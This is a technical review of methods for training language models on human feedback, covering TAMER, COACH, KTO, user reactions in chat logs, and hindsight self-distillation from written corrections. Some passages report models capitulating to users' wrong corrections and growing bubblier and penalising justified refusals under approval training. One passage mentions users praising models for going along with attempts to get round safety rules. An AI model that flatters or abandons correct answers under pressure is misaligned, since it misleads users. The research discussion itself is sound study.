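Researchers who trained agents with live rewards had to decide what to measure a reaction against. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone (2009) introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, the agent treats reactions as scores to predict. It estimates how much approval each action would earn in each situation and takes the action with the highest estimate. When the trainer reacts, the agent moves its estimate part of the way towards the reaction. The agent doesn't add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assume that an attentive trainer has already considered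 an action's long-term effects. If the trainer doesn't react, the estimate stays the same, since the trainer may be satisfied or may have stopped paying attention.

COACH uses the reaction as a measure of improvement. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, model it as the action's *advantage*:

advantage = value of this action − average value of what the agent currently does

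COACH replaces the score minus the baseline in the policy-gradient formula with the trainer's reaction, on the assumption that the trainer has already subtracted the baseline.

The two readings lead to different conclusions when a trainer's praise fades. Suppose a trainer wants a model to correct false premises, and values a correction at 1 and going along with the error at 0. When the model corrects 20 per cent of the time, its average value is 0.2, so a correction has an advantage of 0.8. As the trainer comes to expect corrections, the advantage falls to 0.35 at 65 per cent and 0.05 at 95 per cent, even though the trainer still values each correction at 1.

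Under COACH, praise of 0.05 still makes a correction slightly more likely. Under TAMER, it pulls the agent's estimate for corrections down towards 0.05. If the agent's estimate for a vague answer that avoids the question is 0.3, it will eventually switch to the vague answer, even though nobody has objected to a correction. A trainer who stops giving feedback does no harm under either method, but the problem returns if a system records silence as a score of zero.

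MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of unlearning in a small wheeled robot. Using TAMER and many rapid rewards, they trained it to stay still when it saw a ball and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. Shown both objects, the robot stayed still. They then gave it a single reward, much weaker than the earlier rapid rewards, and it moved forward. With COACH, any reward for staying still strengthens that behaviour. The robot learned all five test behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, but only three with TAMER. These are demonstrations rather than measurements, and the trainer was one of the researchers.

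The researchers studied how people give feedback by having online workers train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each worker that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed examples. The dog behaved that way for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route, a detour that avoided the green squares. Workers rated each step from −50 to 50. The first step of the third round was the same for every dog, but its average rating was +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if alright and −10.8 if good.

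So people praised a mediocre step when it was an improvement and rated it lower when it wasn't. The numbers fit the advantage formula less well. Ratings didn't differ significantly between the group where the dog repeated its usual behaviour and the group where it got worse. Under the formula, a dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of zero, so its rating should have been near zero, and the dog that got worse should have had the lowest rating. The experiment shows that feedback depends on the learner's past behaviour, but not that people report the advantage. Knox and Stone had guessed that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, but they hadn't tested it.

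Earlier researchers had also noticed that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, possibly because they get tired. Users of a chatbot may stop clicking on good answers for either reason.

### Training on unpaired labels

Most developers who want to train a language model on approval signals need a method that works on verdicts recorded earlier. The best-known is Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, or KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which needs only a prompt, one answer and a label of good or bad. It is named after the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge uncertain outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point rather than by their absolute size.

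Like DPO, KTO uses the change in an answer's log-probability since the reference model:

r = log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

It then compares this change with a reference point, z₀:

loss for a good answer = λ_D × [1 − sigmoid(β(r − z₀))]

loss for a bad answer = λ_U × [1 − sigmoid(β(z₀ − r))]

The weights λ_D and λ_U are normally 1. The reference point is the policy's overall KL divergence from the reference model. Calculating it exactly would take too long, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it. They pair each prompt in a small batch with an answer to a different prompt and average the changes in log-probability, using zero if the average is negative.

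At the start, every change is zero and each loss is 0.5. Suppose B has a thumbs-up and training doubles its probability, from 20 to 40 per cent, so that *r* is 0.69. With β at 1 for simplicity, B's loss falls to 0.33. But if the reference point also rises to 0.69, the loss is still 0.5. Making approved answers more probable therefore doesn't reduce the loss if the policy's other answers change just as much. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this forces the policy to learn what made the answer good.

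The reference point is a baseline for how far the model has moved. It doesn't correct for lenient or strict trainers, because no term in the loss depends on who gave the label. KTO treats each label as correct. It also assumes that people judge an answer against everything the model might have written, and that their satisfaction follows a curve adapted from experiments on gambling. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that people almost certainly judge text differently from bets.

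KTO has some protection against wrong labels. An example has most influence when *r* is close to the reference point, and its influence fades as *r* moves far from it in either direction. If the policy has made an answer much less probable and someone has labelled it good, the label has little effect under KTO, whereas DPO gives most weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. This helps when the label is a mistake, but it also means the policy may never learn from difficult examples that are labelled correctly.

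The method also works when good and bad labels are unevenly represented. With one good label for every ten bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving each good label 10 to 15 times the weight of a bad one. One 7-billion-parameter model they trained without 90 per cent of the good examples still did better than a version trained with DPO on all the pairs.

GPT-4 rated KTO's answers at least as good as DPO's across models with 1 to 30 billion weights. The largest gain was on a school mathematics test, where replacing DPO with KTO raised one model's score from 40.0 to 53.5. In another test, the researchers kept only one answer per prompt, which removed 72 per cent of the training data. KTO's answers beat the example answers 63 per cent of the time and DPO's beat them 60 per cent of the time, a difference smaller than the margin of error.

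However, the researchers mostly derived these labels from existing comparisons, calling the winner good and the loser bad, rather than collecting ratings of single answers. Even when they trained on only one answer from each pair, the person who labelled it had seen an alternative. The experiments therefore show that KTO can learn from unpaired labels, but not that it can learn equally well from people who saw one answer with nothing to compare it to.

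Later evidence on code suggests that the choice between KTO and DPO matters little when the labels are reliable. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) compares them on the same pool of programs, counting a program as "good" if it passed its tests. In one set of seven scores, the methods differed by at most about one percentage point, and KTO was ahead on five. A program passes a test or fails it, so differences between lenient and strict graders weren't an issue here either.

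### Where the probability goes after disapproval

When one answer loses probability, others must gain it, and a thumbs-down doesn't indicate which. Suppose a model can give three answers to the Great Wall request. It repeats the claim about the Moon with a probability of 0.6, calls the wall the only human work visible from space with a probability of 0.3, and corrects the user with a probability of 0.1. A trainer gives the Moon answer a thumbs-down, and training reduces that answer's probability to 0.3.

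| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visible from the Moon (false) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Only human work visible from space (false) | 0.3 | 0.525 |
| Correction | 0.1 | 0.175 |

The combined probability of the remaining answers rises from 0.4 to 0.7. If they share the gain in proportion to their previous probabilities, each probability is multiplied by 1.75. The other false answer is now the most likely, although nobody has judged it. The correction is also more likely than before, but still only a third as likely as that false answer.

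The formula for the best policy in the previous section gives this proportional sharing if the two unjudged answers have equal scores. With β at 1, scoring the Moon answer 1.25 points lower than the other two produces these numbers. Actual training can give the more probable answer more than its proportional share. In a simplified model with one adjustable number per answer, a policy-gradient step against the Moon answer raises the number for the other falsehood three times as much as the number for the correction, because the falsehood starts out three times as likely. In a real network the answers also share weights, so the thumbs-down might make both falsehoods less likely, or make the model less likely to write about the wall at all.

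Approval is more specific than disapproval because it identifies an answer that should become more likely. If a thumbs-up raises the correction's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the probabilities of the two falsehoods fall proportionally, from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.2. But the trainer hasn't judged the answers that become less likely, and in another case some of them might have been good.

This is a minor problem for a live trainer. In TAMER, disapproval lowers the estimate for one action until the agent tries its next choice, which the trainer can also reject. Knox and Stone found that this provided enough exploration for their tasks. With a stored thumbs-down, the developer can't get a verdict on a second answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues mention that when a model has already had supervised fine-tuning on the good answers, KTO tends to spread the probability it takes from bad answers across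 others, which at least avoids moving it all to one alternative.

### What users' clicks and behaviour indicate

Users rarely click to rate an answer. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examines nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6 per cent. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's AI chatbot give a heart, called a Love reaction, to about 0.1 per cent of messages.

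Users click feedback buttons more in some kinds of conversation than in others. Hearts on Meta's chatbot are most common in conversations about companionship with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and users often add one as a warm goodbye. A model trained on hearts will therefore learn little from conversations about tasks like debugging a spreadsheet.

Users' next messages are a more plentiful source of feedback than clicks. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the tone of each message that followed an answer. About 7 per cent of all turns were negative and 1 per cent positive, more than 13 times the share with a click. The labels matched human judgement in 75 per cent of a sample. At first the classifier often mistook pasted error messages for anger, so the researchers had to separate the developer's own words from computer output. *Human-centric Dialog Training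 via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a study of chatbots, had already found that users' laughter and tone correlated with their upvotes and downvotes.

A person's tone shows how they felt about an answer, not whether it was right. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

A user may rephrase a request because the answer was poor or because the request was unclear. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) count rephrasing as negative feedback, along with pointing out an error and asking for missing information. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections. Later in a conversation, more than half of the messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. Refusals explained little of this negative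 feedback, since they made up less than 3 per cent of the model's answers and were about as common before praise as before complaints.

Some complaints express new preferences. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The first recipe wasn't wrong, and the next person who asks for pasta may not want a vegan recipe. In the paper, a model sorted complaints from real conversations and classified only 48 per cent as ones that should affect answers to everyone who asks the same question.

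Praise can mislead too. In LMSYS, one of the two collections Liu and colleagues studied, people had come to test chatbots, and many praised a model for going along with an attempt to get round its safety rules. The requests that drew praise were of lower quality than average in LMSYS, but of higher quality than average in WildChat, where people mostly used a chatbot for ordinary tasks.

Departures are the weakest evidence. A third of the conversations in the Google logs had only one user message, after which the developer may have got what they needed or given up. Developers whose messages had been more positive over four weeks were slightly more likely to use the assistant in the next four, with a correlation of 0.15. On Meta's chatbot, new users who gave hearts to a 10 percentage point higher share of answers on the first day had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second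 week. For thumbs-ups, the odds were 5 per cent higher. Han and colleagues caution that long-term signals, such as whether a user returns to the service, are much harder to predict from an answer than hearts are. Nam and colleagues suggest that frequent requests for a new answer might indicate frustration, but they didn't test this.

### Logged reactions as training data

Liu and colleagues tested whether training on such reactions improves a model. They used GPT-4o-mini to find praise and complaints in the two collections, then trained two 7-billion-weight models, Vicuna and Mistral, with KTO to make praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models without feedback, on new answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to randomly chosen prompts. GPT-4 graded all the models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and to 500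 longer and harder questions from WildBench.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO, LMSYS reactions | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
| KTO, WildChat reactions | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers, random WildChat prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |

KTO helped Mistral, which started from much lower scores, especially with the reactions from ordinary use. It barely changed Vicuna's results on the easy questions and worsened them on the hard ones. The new answers gave better results in every column, but they came from a stronger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. The labels were also poor. On the fully annotated conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36 per cent of the feedback, and 39 per cent of what it flagged was something else. KTO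 might do better with accurate labels, though they would still include praise for breaking safety rules.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether complaints could at least be used to identify the prompts a model most needs to practise. They replaced the random prompts with prompts that had drawn complaints, which GPT-4o-mini then answered. On MT-Bench, Vicuna improved and Mistral got worse. Neither improved on WildBench.

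Meta had far more data and could test the result on real users. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether users would give an answer a heart, and counted every answer without one as a negative. If users stopped reacting to something the chatbot always did well, the reward model would therefore learn to score it lower. It still predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts that users later gave.

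The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model using this score alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. They repeatedly sampled four answers and trained the model on the one that scored best. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, giving hearts a small weight raised their rate by 9.7 per cent, and a larger weight raised it by 28 per cent. If users had previously given hearts to about 10 messages in 10,000, the larger increase would bring that to about 13. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The most visible change was a bubblier tone. The reward model also tended to penalise justified refusals, because users rarely give them hearts, and filtering the data barely helped. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which a later section examines, is a better-known case of training on users' approval.

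Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that poor grading has made user feedback look less useful than it is. They did no training, but had two models revise 1,000 answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. According to an AI judge, the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70 to 89 per cent for the larger model and from 26 to 53 per cent for the smaller one. But a judge that compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint often missed the improvement. When only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, this judge chose it 34 per cent of the time for the larger model and 54 per cent for the smaller one.

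This could explain some of the disappointing scores that Liu and colleagues reported, since a model graded those too. The evidence is firmer for 2,000 answers into which Don-Yehiya and colleagues inserted errors. For these answers, the judge's verdicts on whether a revision fixed the problem agreed well with human checks (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and showing the larger model the complaint increased its success rate from 86 to 96 per cent. For real conversations the kappa was only 0.24, so the gains there are much less certain. The revising models could also read what the user had objected to, which a thumbs-down doesn't reveal.

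## How is a correction in words turned into a change in the model?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Is water wet? Answer YES or NO," and it replies, "YES, water is wet." The user writes back, "I said YES or NO only." A person can tell from this what the answer should have been, but the message contains no score for a training algorithm to maximise and no finished answer for the model to imitate. (An edit, discussed in the next section, does supply a finished answer.) The model can respond to the complaint within the conversation, but to change the model's weights, the developer has to convert the complaint into a form that training can use.

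Some methods use the correction to produce a better answer and train the model to imitate it. Others reduce the correction to a label or a score. A more recent method compares the probabilities the model assigns to its own words with and without the correction in its input, and trains on the difference.

### Imitating a better answer

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a small-talk chatbot that asked users for a better answer when they seemed displeased. It said, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" In a sample of 200 users' replies, 53 per cent were lines the bot could have used word for word, such as "my favorite food is pizza". The others were suggestions, instructions or lists of options. The researchers left the replies as they were and trained the bot to predict them, alongside its main task of predicting what a person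 would say next.

The test was to pick a person's actual next line from 20 candidates. A bot trained on 20,000 examples of human conversation got 30.3 per cent right, and adding 60,000 pieces of feedback raised this to 37.8 per cent. When the bot already had 131,000 human examples, the same feedback added only about one percentage point. Training the bot on its own replies made it worse, even when the researchers kept only the replies that users seemed to like.

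Large language models made it possible to automate the rewriting. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) applied this to summaries of Reddit posts. An annotator read a summary and described its most important fault in their own words. A GPT-3 model that could follow instructions then used this criticism to write five new versions and picked the one that seemed to incorporate the criticism best. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce the chosen version from the post alone, so that it learned to write the improved summary without being told what to fix.

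The rewrites were better than the originals, though only partly because of the criticism. People preferred the rewrite 59 per cent of the time when the model had been told only to improve the summary, 64 per cent when it had also seen the criticism, and 69 per cent when it chose the best of five rewrites. Even these chosen rewrites addressed the annotator's main point only 57 per cent of the time, so the model was often trained to imitate a summary that still had the fault the annotator had described.

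After GPT-3 was trained on 5,000 rewrites, its summaries beat human-written ones 31.3 per cent of the time. Training it on the human-written summaries instead gave 28.9 per cent, but each figure has a margin of about 1.7 points, so the difference may be chance. Scheurer and colleagues also trained a reward model on comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the fine-tuned model. In a separate evaluation, the summaries it picked were about level with the human-written ones, beating them 50.8 per cent of the time.

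The quality of the feedback seems to matter a lot. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), an earlier version of the work, used 100 pieces of feedback to produce summaries that people preferred to the reference summaries about 51 per cent of the time. The researchers had written that feedback themselves, often describing what the summary should include. When the later project used 100 pieces of more varied feedback from hired annotators, its model did worse than the one that had written the original summaries. The reference summaries were also much better in the later project, so the two sets of win rates aren't directly comparable.

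In 2023, only very large models could use criticism reliably. When Scheurer and colleagues asked models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, GPT-3 with 175 billion weights produced exactly the right sentence 38.5 per cent of the time, and the 6.7-billion-weight version did so 8.2 per cent of the time. By 2026, researchers were training models of 4 to 8 billion weights on written feedback.

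### Adding a reward to the rewrite

Imitation treats every chosen rewrite as equally worth copying. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, also score the rewrite. The model makes a first attempt, receives a written critique and tries again, and a program or an AI judge scores both attempts. Training then changes how probable the second attempt is *given the original prompt alone*, with this weight:

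weight = score of the second attempt − average score of the first attempts

The choice of baseline can determine whether the model learns anything from a successful critique. Suppose a quarter of first attempts are correct, and all second attempts, made after a critique, are correct. If the baseline is the average of the second attempts, as is usual in this kind of training, each weight is 1 − 1 = 0 and the model learns nothing. If the baseline is the average of the first attempts, each weight is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Using the second-attempt average causes problems even when some second attempts fail. If 95 per cent are correct and the developer samples eight at a time, all eight will be correct in about two-thirds of the batches, and every weight in those batches will be zero.

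Song and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for both attempts in the conversation. The model learned to use critiques, but on most tests its first attempts were hardly better than after ordinary training without critiques. That is a poor result for users, who want a good answer the first time. But on one logic puzzle, 95 per cent of first attempts were correct, compared with 12.5 per cent after ordinary training.

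In a second method, the model learns to predict the critique as well as to earn rewards. Developers add the following loss to ordinary training:

loss = −log π(critique | prompt, answer)

This revives the idea behind Hancock and colleagues' bot. The loss doesn't include a corrected answer, so it isn't obvious why first attempts should improve. Song and colleagues argue that a model which rarely succeeds gets very little information from its rewards, while every failed attempt still provides a critique to learn from. They support this with a mathematical analysis of a much simplified model.

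Both methods did better than training on scores alone. The learner was a Llama model with 8 billion weights, and the figures are for first attempts, without any critique.

| Test | Before training | Scores only | Learning from rewrites | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
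| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (writing, out of 10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains were largest on tests that resembled the training tasks. They also depended on a very capable critic, a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. A user's complaint is usually shorter and less careful than that model's critiques, and most conversations have no program that can score the second attempt.

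### Reducing the message to a label

Finding out only whether the user was satisfied takes much less work. Hancock and colleagues needed to know this to decide when their bot should ask for help, so they trained a classifier on crowdworkers' ratings of its replies. They counted a rating of 1 out of 5 as dissatisfied and 3 or more as satisfied, and dropped the 2s to keep the groups distinct. With 1,000 examples, the classifier caught 84 per cent of the bad replies, and 84 per cent of the replies it flagged were in fact bad. Searching users' responses for typical complaining phrases was right slightly more often but caught only 27 per cent of the bad replies. Using the bot's own uncertainty was almost useless, because catching most of its mistakes meant flagging nearly every reply. The researchers observe that a mistake is easier to recognise from the user's reaction than to predict.

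Once a message has become a label, the methods for thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs apply. Liu and colleagues trained on praise and complaints this way, using KTO (see the previous section). But "I said YES or NO only" and "that's the wrong country" both get the label "bad", so the model has to learn from many examples what each user had already said was wrong.

Song and colleagues measured part of this loss. They replaced each critique with a sentence that said only whether the previous answer was correct, and left the rest of the training from rewrites unchanged. The model's first attempts improved less than with full critiques, on both the logic puzzles and the mathematics. Some researchers keep more of the message by having another model convert it into separate rewards for individual words or passages. Song and colleagues object that this still turns language into numbers much like ordinary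 rewards.

### Comparing the answer with hindsight

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use the full wording of the complaint without generating a new answer. They give the model the original request again, together with the user's next message and an instruction to be guided by it, and compute the probability the model assigns to each token of the answer the user complained about. The model given this message is called the *hindsight policy*. It acts as a teacher for the same model without the message, a form of training called *self-distillation*.

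Let *x* be the conversation up to the answer, *o* the user's next message and yᵢ the token at position *i*. The token's advantage is:

Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)]

A positive advantage makes the token more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the question about water as an example. With invented probabilities, the calculation might go like this:

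| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with the complaint | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , (comma) | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.5 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.06 |

Nearly all the blame goes to the comma, because the answer should have stopped there. A clause has to follow a comma, so knowing about the complaint makes little difference to how likely "water" is. A thumbs-down would have made the whole answer less likely, including "YES", which was exactly what the user wanted.

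The comparison also shows what should have come instead. Suppose the model ends its answer after "YES" with a probability of 0.30, and the complaint raises this to 0.93. This gives stopping an advantage of +1.1. Training averages over the tokens the model might choose at each position, so it makes stopping more likely as it makes the comma less likely. Unlike a thumbs-down, the hindsight policy therefore directs where the comma's lost probability goes.

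Equivalently, the method reduces the KL divergence between the ordinary policy and the hindsight policy at each position in the answer. The hindsight policy stays fixed during each update, so the student moves towards the teacher. In their experiments, the researchers estimate the update from one token at each position, which saves computation and gives the same result on average.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also relate the method to reward maximisation. If users choose their messages according to how much they value the conversation, and if the hindsight policy updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, an answer's total advantage equals the user's hidden reward for it, apart from a normalising term. They call these assumptions idealised, and the second fails badly for complaints. "I said YES or NO only" is most likely to follow an answer that was too long, so a strict Bayesian update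 would make long answers *more* probable. The method works because the model is prompted to treat the message as guidance for its answer and can usually do so.

### Training on 14,000 conversations

To test the method on real users' conversations, Kleine Buening and colleagues took 14,000 from WildFeedback, a selection from the WildChat logs that favours complaints, corrections and requests for changes. These contained about 50,000 answers followed by another message from the user. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the models being trained learned from reactions to other models' answers. The researchers also trained one model on the same number of conversations drawn at random from WildChat.

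| Test | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after (selected) | Qwen3-8B after (random) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, mathematics and coding | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
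| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

With the selected conversations, the larger model improved on every test. The smaller one, Qwen3-4B, improved much more on general requests but got worse at mathematics and coding. The larger model also got worse at both when it trained on random conversations. The researchers chose the learning rate by trying several on Qwen3-4B, which may account for some of its large gain. Two versions of another model, Olmo 3, changed only slightly. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best when a model is already good at interpreting what users say.

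Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B directly on the logged answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains didn't come from copying those answers. Many of the answers were from weaker models, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

Many messages in a chat log aren't feedback, so the method needs to ignore them. In illustrative examples, the advantages were close to zero when the user changed the subject, for instance by asking for 27 times 4 after receiving an email draft. When the user asked for a more formal email, words such as "Hey" and "Just" had large negative advantages. The results from random conversations also suggest that irrelevant messages do little harm, although they dilute the benefit.

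### When the teacher can't use the feedback

A hindsight policy can only teach what it can infer from the user's message, so "I said YES or NO only" helps more than "this is useless", which doesn't identify the fault. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar problem in reasoning and software agents. Raw error signals alone weren't enough for effective training because they showed that an attempt had failed but not which decision had caused the failure. Giving the teacher an explicit diagnosis, along with lessons saved from earlier failures, recovered much of the lost performance.

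Showing the teacher a correct solution doesn't necessarily help either. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) compares a teacher that has seen only the correct solution with one that has also read a critique of the student's attempt. When the critique was accurate, the teacher's probabilities changed most at the student's errors and moved towards words that begin a self-correction. Neither happened when the teacher had seen only the solution. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) reports that a teacher that had seen a complete successful attempt could leave the student worse than before training, because the teacher rewarded copying that attempt instead of making the right choice at the current step.

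These results support using corrections in words, as long as the corrections are specific. They also suggest that developers might do better to interpret a user's message before showing it to the teacher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one comparison in which advice extracted from critiques worked better than the critiques themselves.

### When the user is wrong

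A user's correction can also be wrong. Suppose the model correctly says that the Great Wall isn't visible from the Moon, and the user replies, "No, astronauts have seen it from there." If the model drops its correct answer because the user objects, even though the user has given no reason that should change it, this is called *capitulation*. Within the conversation, the result is one bad reply. Training on the objection could spread the error to the first answer other users receive, before they object.

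How much the model learns from the objection depends on how much the objection changes the hindsight policy's probabilities. Suppose the model originally gave the word "false" in "That claim is false" a probability of 0.70. If the hindsight policy lowers this to 0.20 after the objection, the advantage is −1.25, and training pushes the model away from its correct answer. If the probability only falls to 0.65, the advantage is −0.07 and little changes. (These figures are invented too.) The model's tendency to defer to users therefore becomes part of its training signal.

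Users' silence could make this worse. If 100 people receive the correct answer and 90 of them accept it, most of those 90 will move on to something else, which produces advantages near zero. The other ten, who believe the story about the Moon, are likely to object. The strongest training signal about a correct answer may therefore come from the minority who are wrong about it. However, Kleine Buening and colleagues noticed slightly positive advantages after some changes of subject, which would offset part of this effect.

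Research on how models respond to challenges in conversation gives some reason to expect the hindsight policy to defer to the user. In tests on factual questions, *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges offering no new answer made models abandon correct answers but didn't lead them to fix wrong ones. When a user did state an answer, that answer accounted for almost all of the persuasive effect. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that an uninformative challenge can help a model correct itself if it has room to reason before answering. The hindsight policy can't reason first because it only assigns probabilities to an existing answer, and its prompt tells it to be guided by the user's message. But neither study trained a model on the hindsight policy, so they don't establish how much damage mistaken corrections would do in that training.

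The closest evidence from feedback itself comes from models acting as tutors. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Byeon and colleagues in which tutors weaker in a subject were more likely to turn a correct first attempt into a wrong one.

Even justified corrections may teach a model to agree with users who are wrong. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes training a model on arithmetic problems in which the user had already given the correct answer and the model confirmed it. The model learned to confirm users' incorrect answers too. In hindsight training, the student doesn't see the user's latest message, so it can't simply learn to agree with it. But its prompt can include earlier messages from the same conversation, and it could learn to defer to those.

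The older methods differ in how well they would catch a mistaken correction. Scheurer and colleagues chose the rewrite that best incorporated the criticism, which would favour a false summary if the criticism was false. Song and colleagues' method has some protection because it scores the second attempt independently. If a bad critique leads to a wrong answer, that answer scores 0. With a baseline of 0.25, its weight is −0.25, so training makes it less likely. This protection depends on accurate scoring. A program can check a logic puzzle, but an AI judge might share the user's misconception about the Moon.

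Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiment with mistaken users. They tested personalisation with simulated users who commented only on style, where a preference can't be wrong, and they told the AI judge to ignore factual correctness. They also ran Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and its score barely changed, from 36.6 to 36.5 per cent. This is mildly reassuring about training on ordinary conversations, but it doesn't show what happens to the particular facts that users dispute. The researchers also didn't count how many of the users' corrections were wrong.

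The paper acknowledges that the method can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to manipulate the model, and suggests adding principles to the hindsight prompt on how to interpret what users say. In the Great Wall example, the model might be told to accept corrections about what the user wants but to check corrections about facts, though it would still have to know that the user was wrong.

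## How do corrections and preferences differ as training signals?

A trainer who believes the Great Wall is visible from the Moon can mislead a model with either kind of feedback, by choosing the false answer over the true one or by "correcting" the true one. But the developer gets different data in each case, and has to make different guesses about what the trainer meant.

| | Preference comparison | Correction |
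|---|---|---|
| What the trainer does | Reads two answers and picks one | Says what is wrong with one answer, or rewrites it |
| What the developer records | The prompt, both answers and the choice | The prompt, the answer, and a remark or an edited version |
| What training has to assume | Trainers choose answers according to a hidden score | Which other corrections the trainer could have made, and how much effort they were willing to spend |
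| How it goes wrong | Both answers are bad, or the trainer picks one for a superficial reason such as length | The trainer fixes only part of the answer, adds an error or imposes a personal taste |

### How much information each carries

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice between two answers therefore carries at most one bit. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) gives this limit as a reason to collect remarks instead. A choice carries less when its outcome is predictable. If 88 per cent of trainers choose answer B over answer A, each choice carries 0.53 bits on average. Ranking nine answers, as some of the InstructGPT contractors did, gives 36 pairwise comparisons but at most 18.5 bits, because there are only 362,880 possible orders.

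A small edit can carry as much information as that ranking. A trainer who replaces one word in a nine-word sentence, with 50,000 words to choose from, picks one of 450,000 possible edits, so the edit carries up to 18.8 bits. Not all of this information is useful, since the choice between "cannot" and "can't", for example, hardly matters.

A correction can also supply an answer that the model would almost never write. In a comparison, trainers usually choose between the model's own answers, so an answer with a one-in-a-million probability is unlikely to come up. A trainer who writes that answer gives the model an example to imitate.

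People can often judge an answer they couldn't have written. In Christiano and colleagues' experiment, people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by picking the better of two clips, without needing to know how to move its joints. An editor can add only what they know or can look up, so a model that imitates edits takes on the editor's limits. The edited answer may still be better than either the model or the editor would have produced alone, because the editor keeps the parts that were already good. Comparisons also require the trainer to be able to tell which answer is better, but that is usually easier than writing one.

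Yang and colleagues compared two ways for people to teach a robot arm how they wanted it to move. Users either watched one movement and said how it should change, for example "move farther from the stove", or watched two movements and chose one. With corrections, the robot's behaviour received ratings 23.9 per cent higher on average than with choices, and teaching was 11.3 per cent more time-efficient. The researchers had first trained the system on pairs of movements with descriptions of how they differed, so it could already relate phrases like "farther from the stove" to movements. A language model learns much of what such phrases mean in pretraining, but a correction to a chatbot's answer can be far vaguer than one about distance.

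### Feedback as a choice from a set

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe many kinds of feedback with a single formula. They treat the person as choosing an option *c* from a set *C*, where better options are more likely choices:

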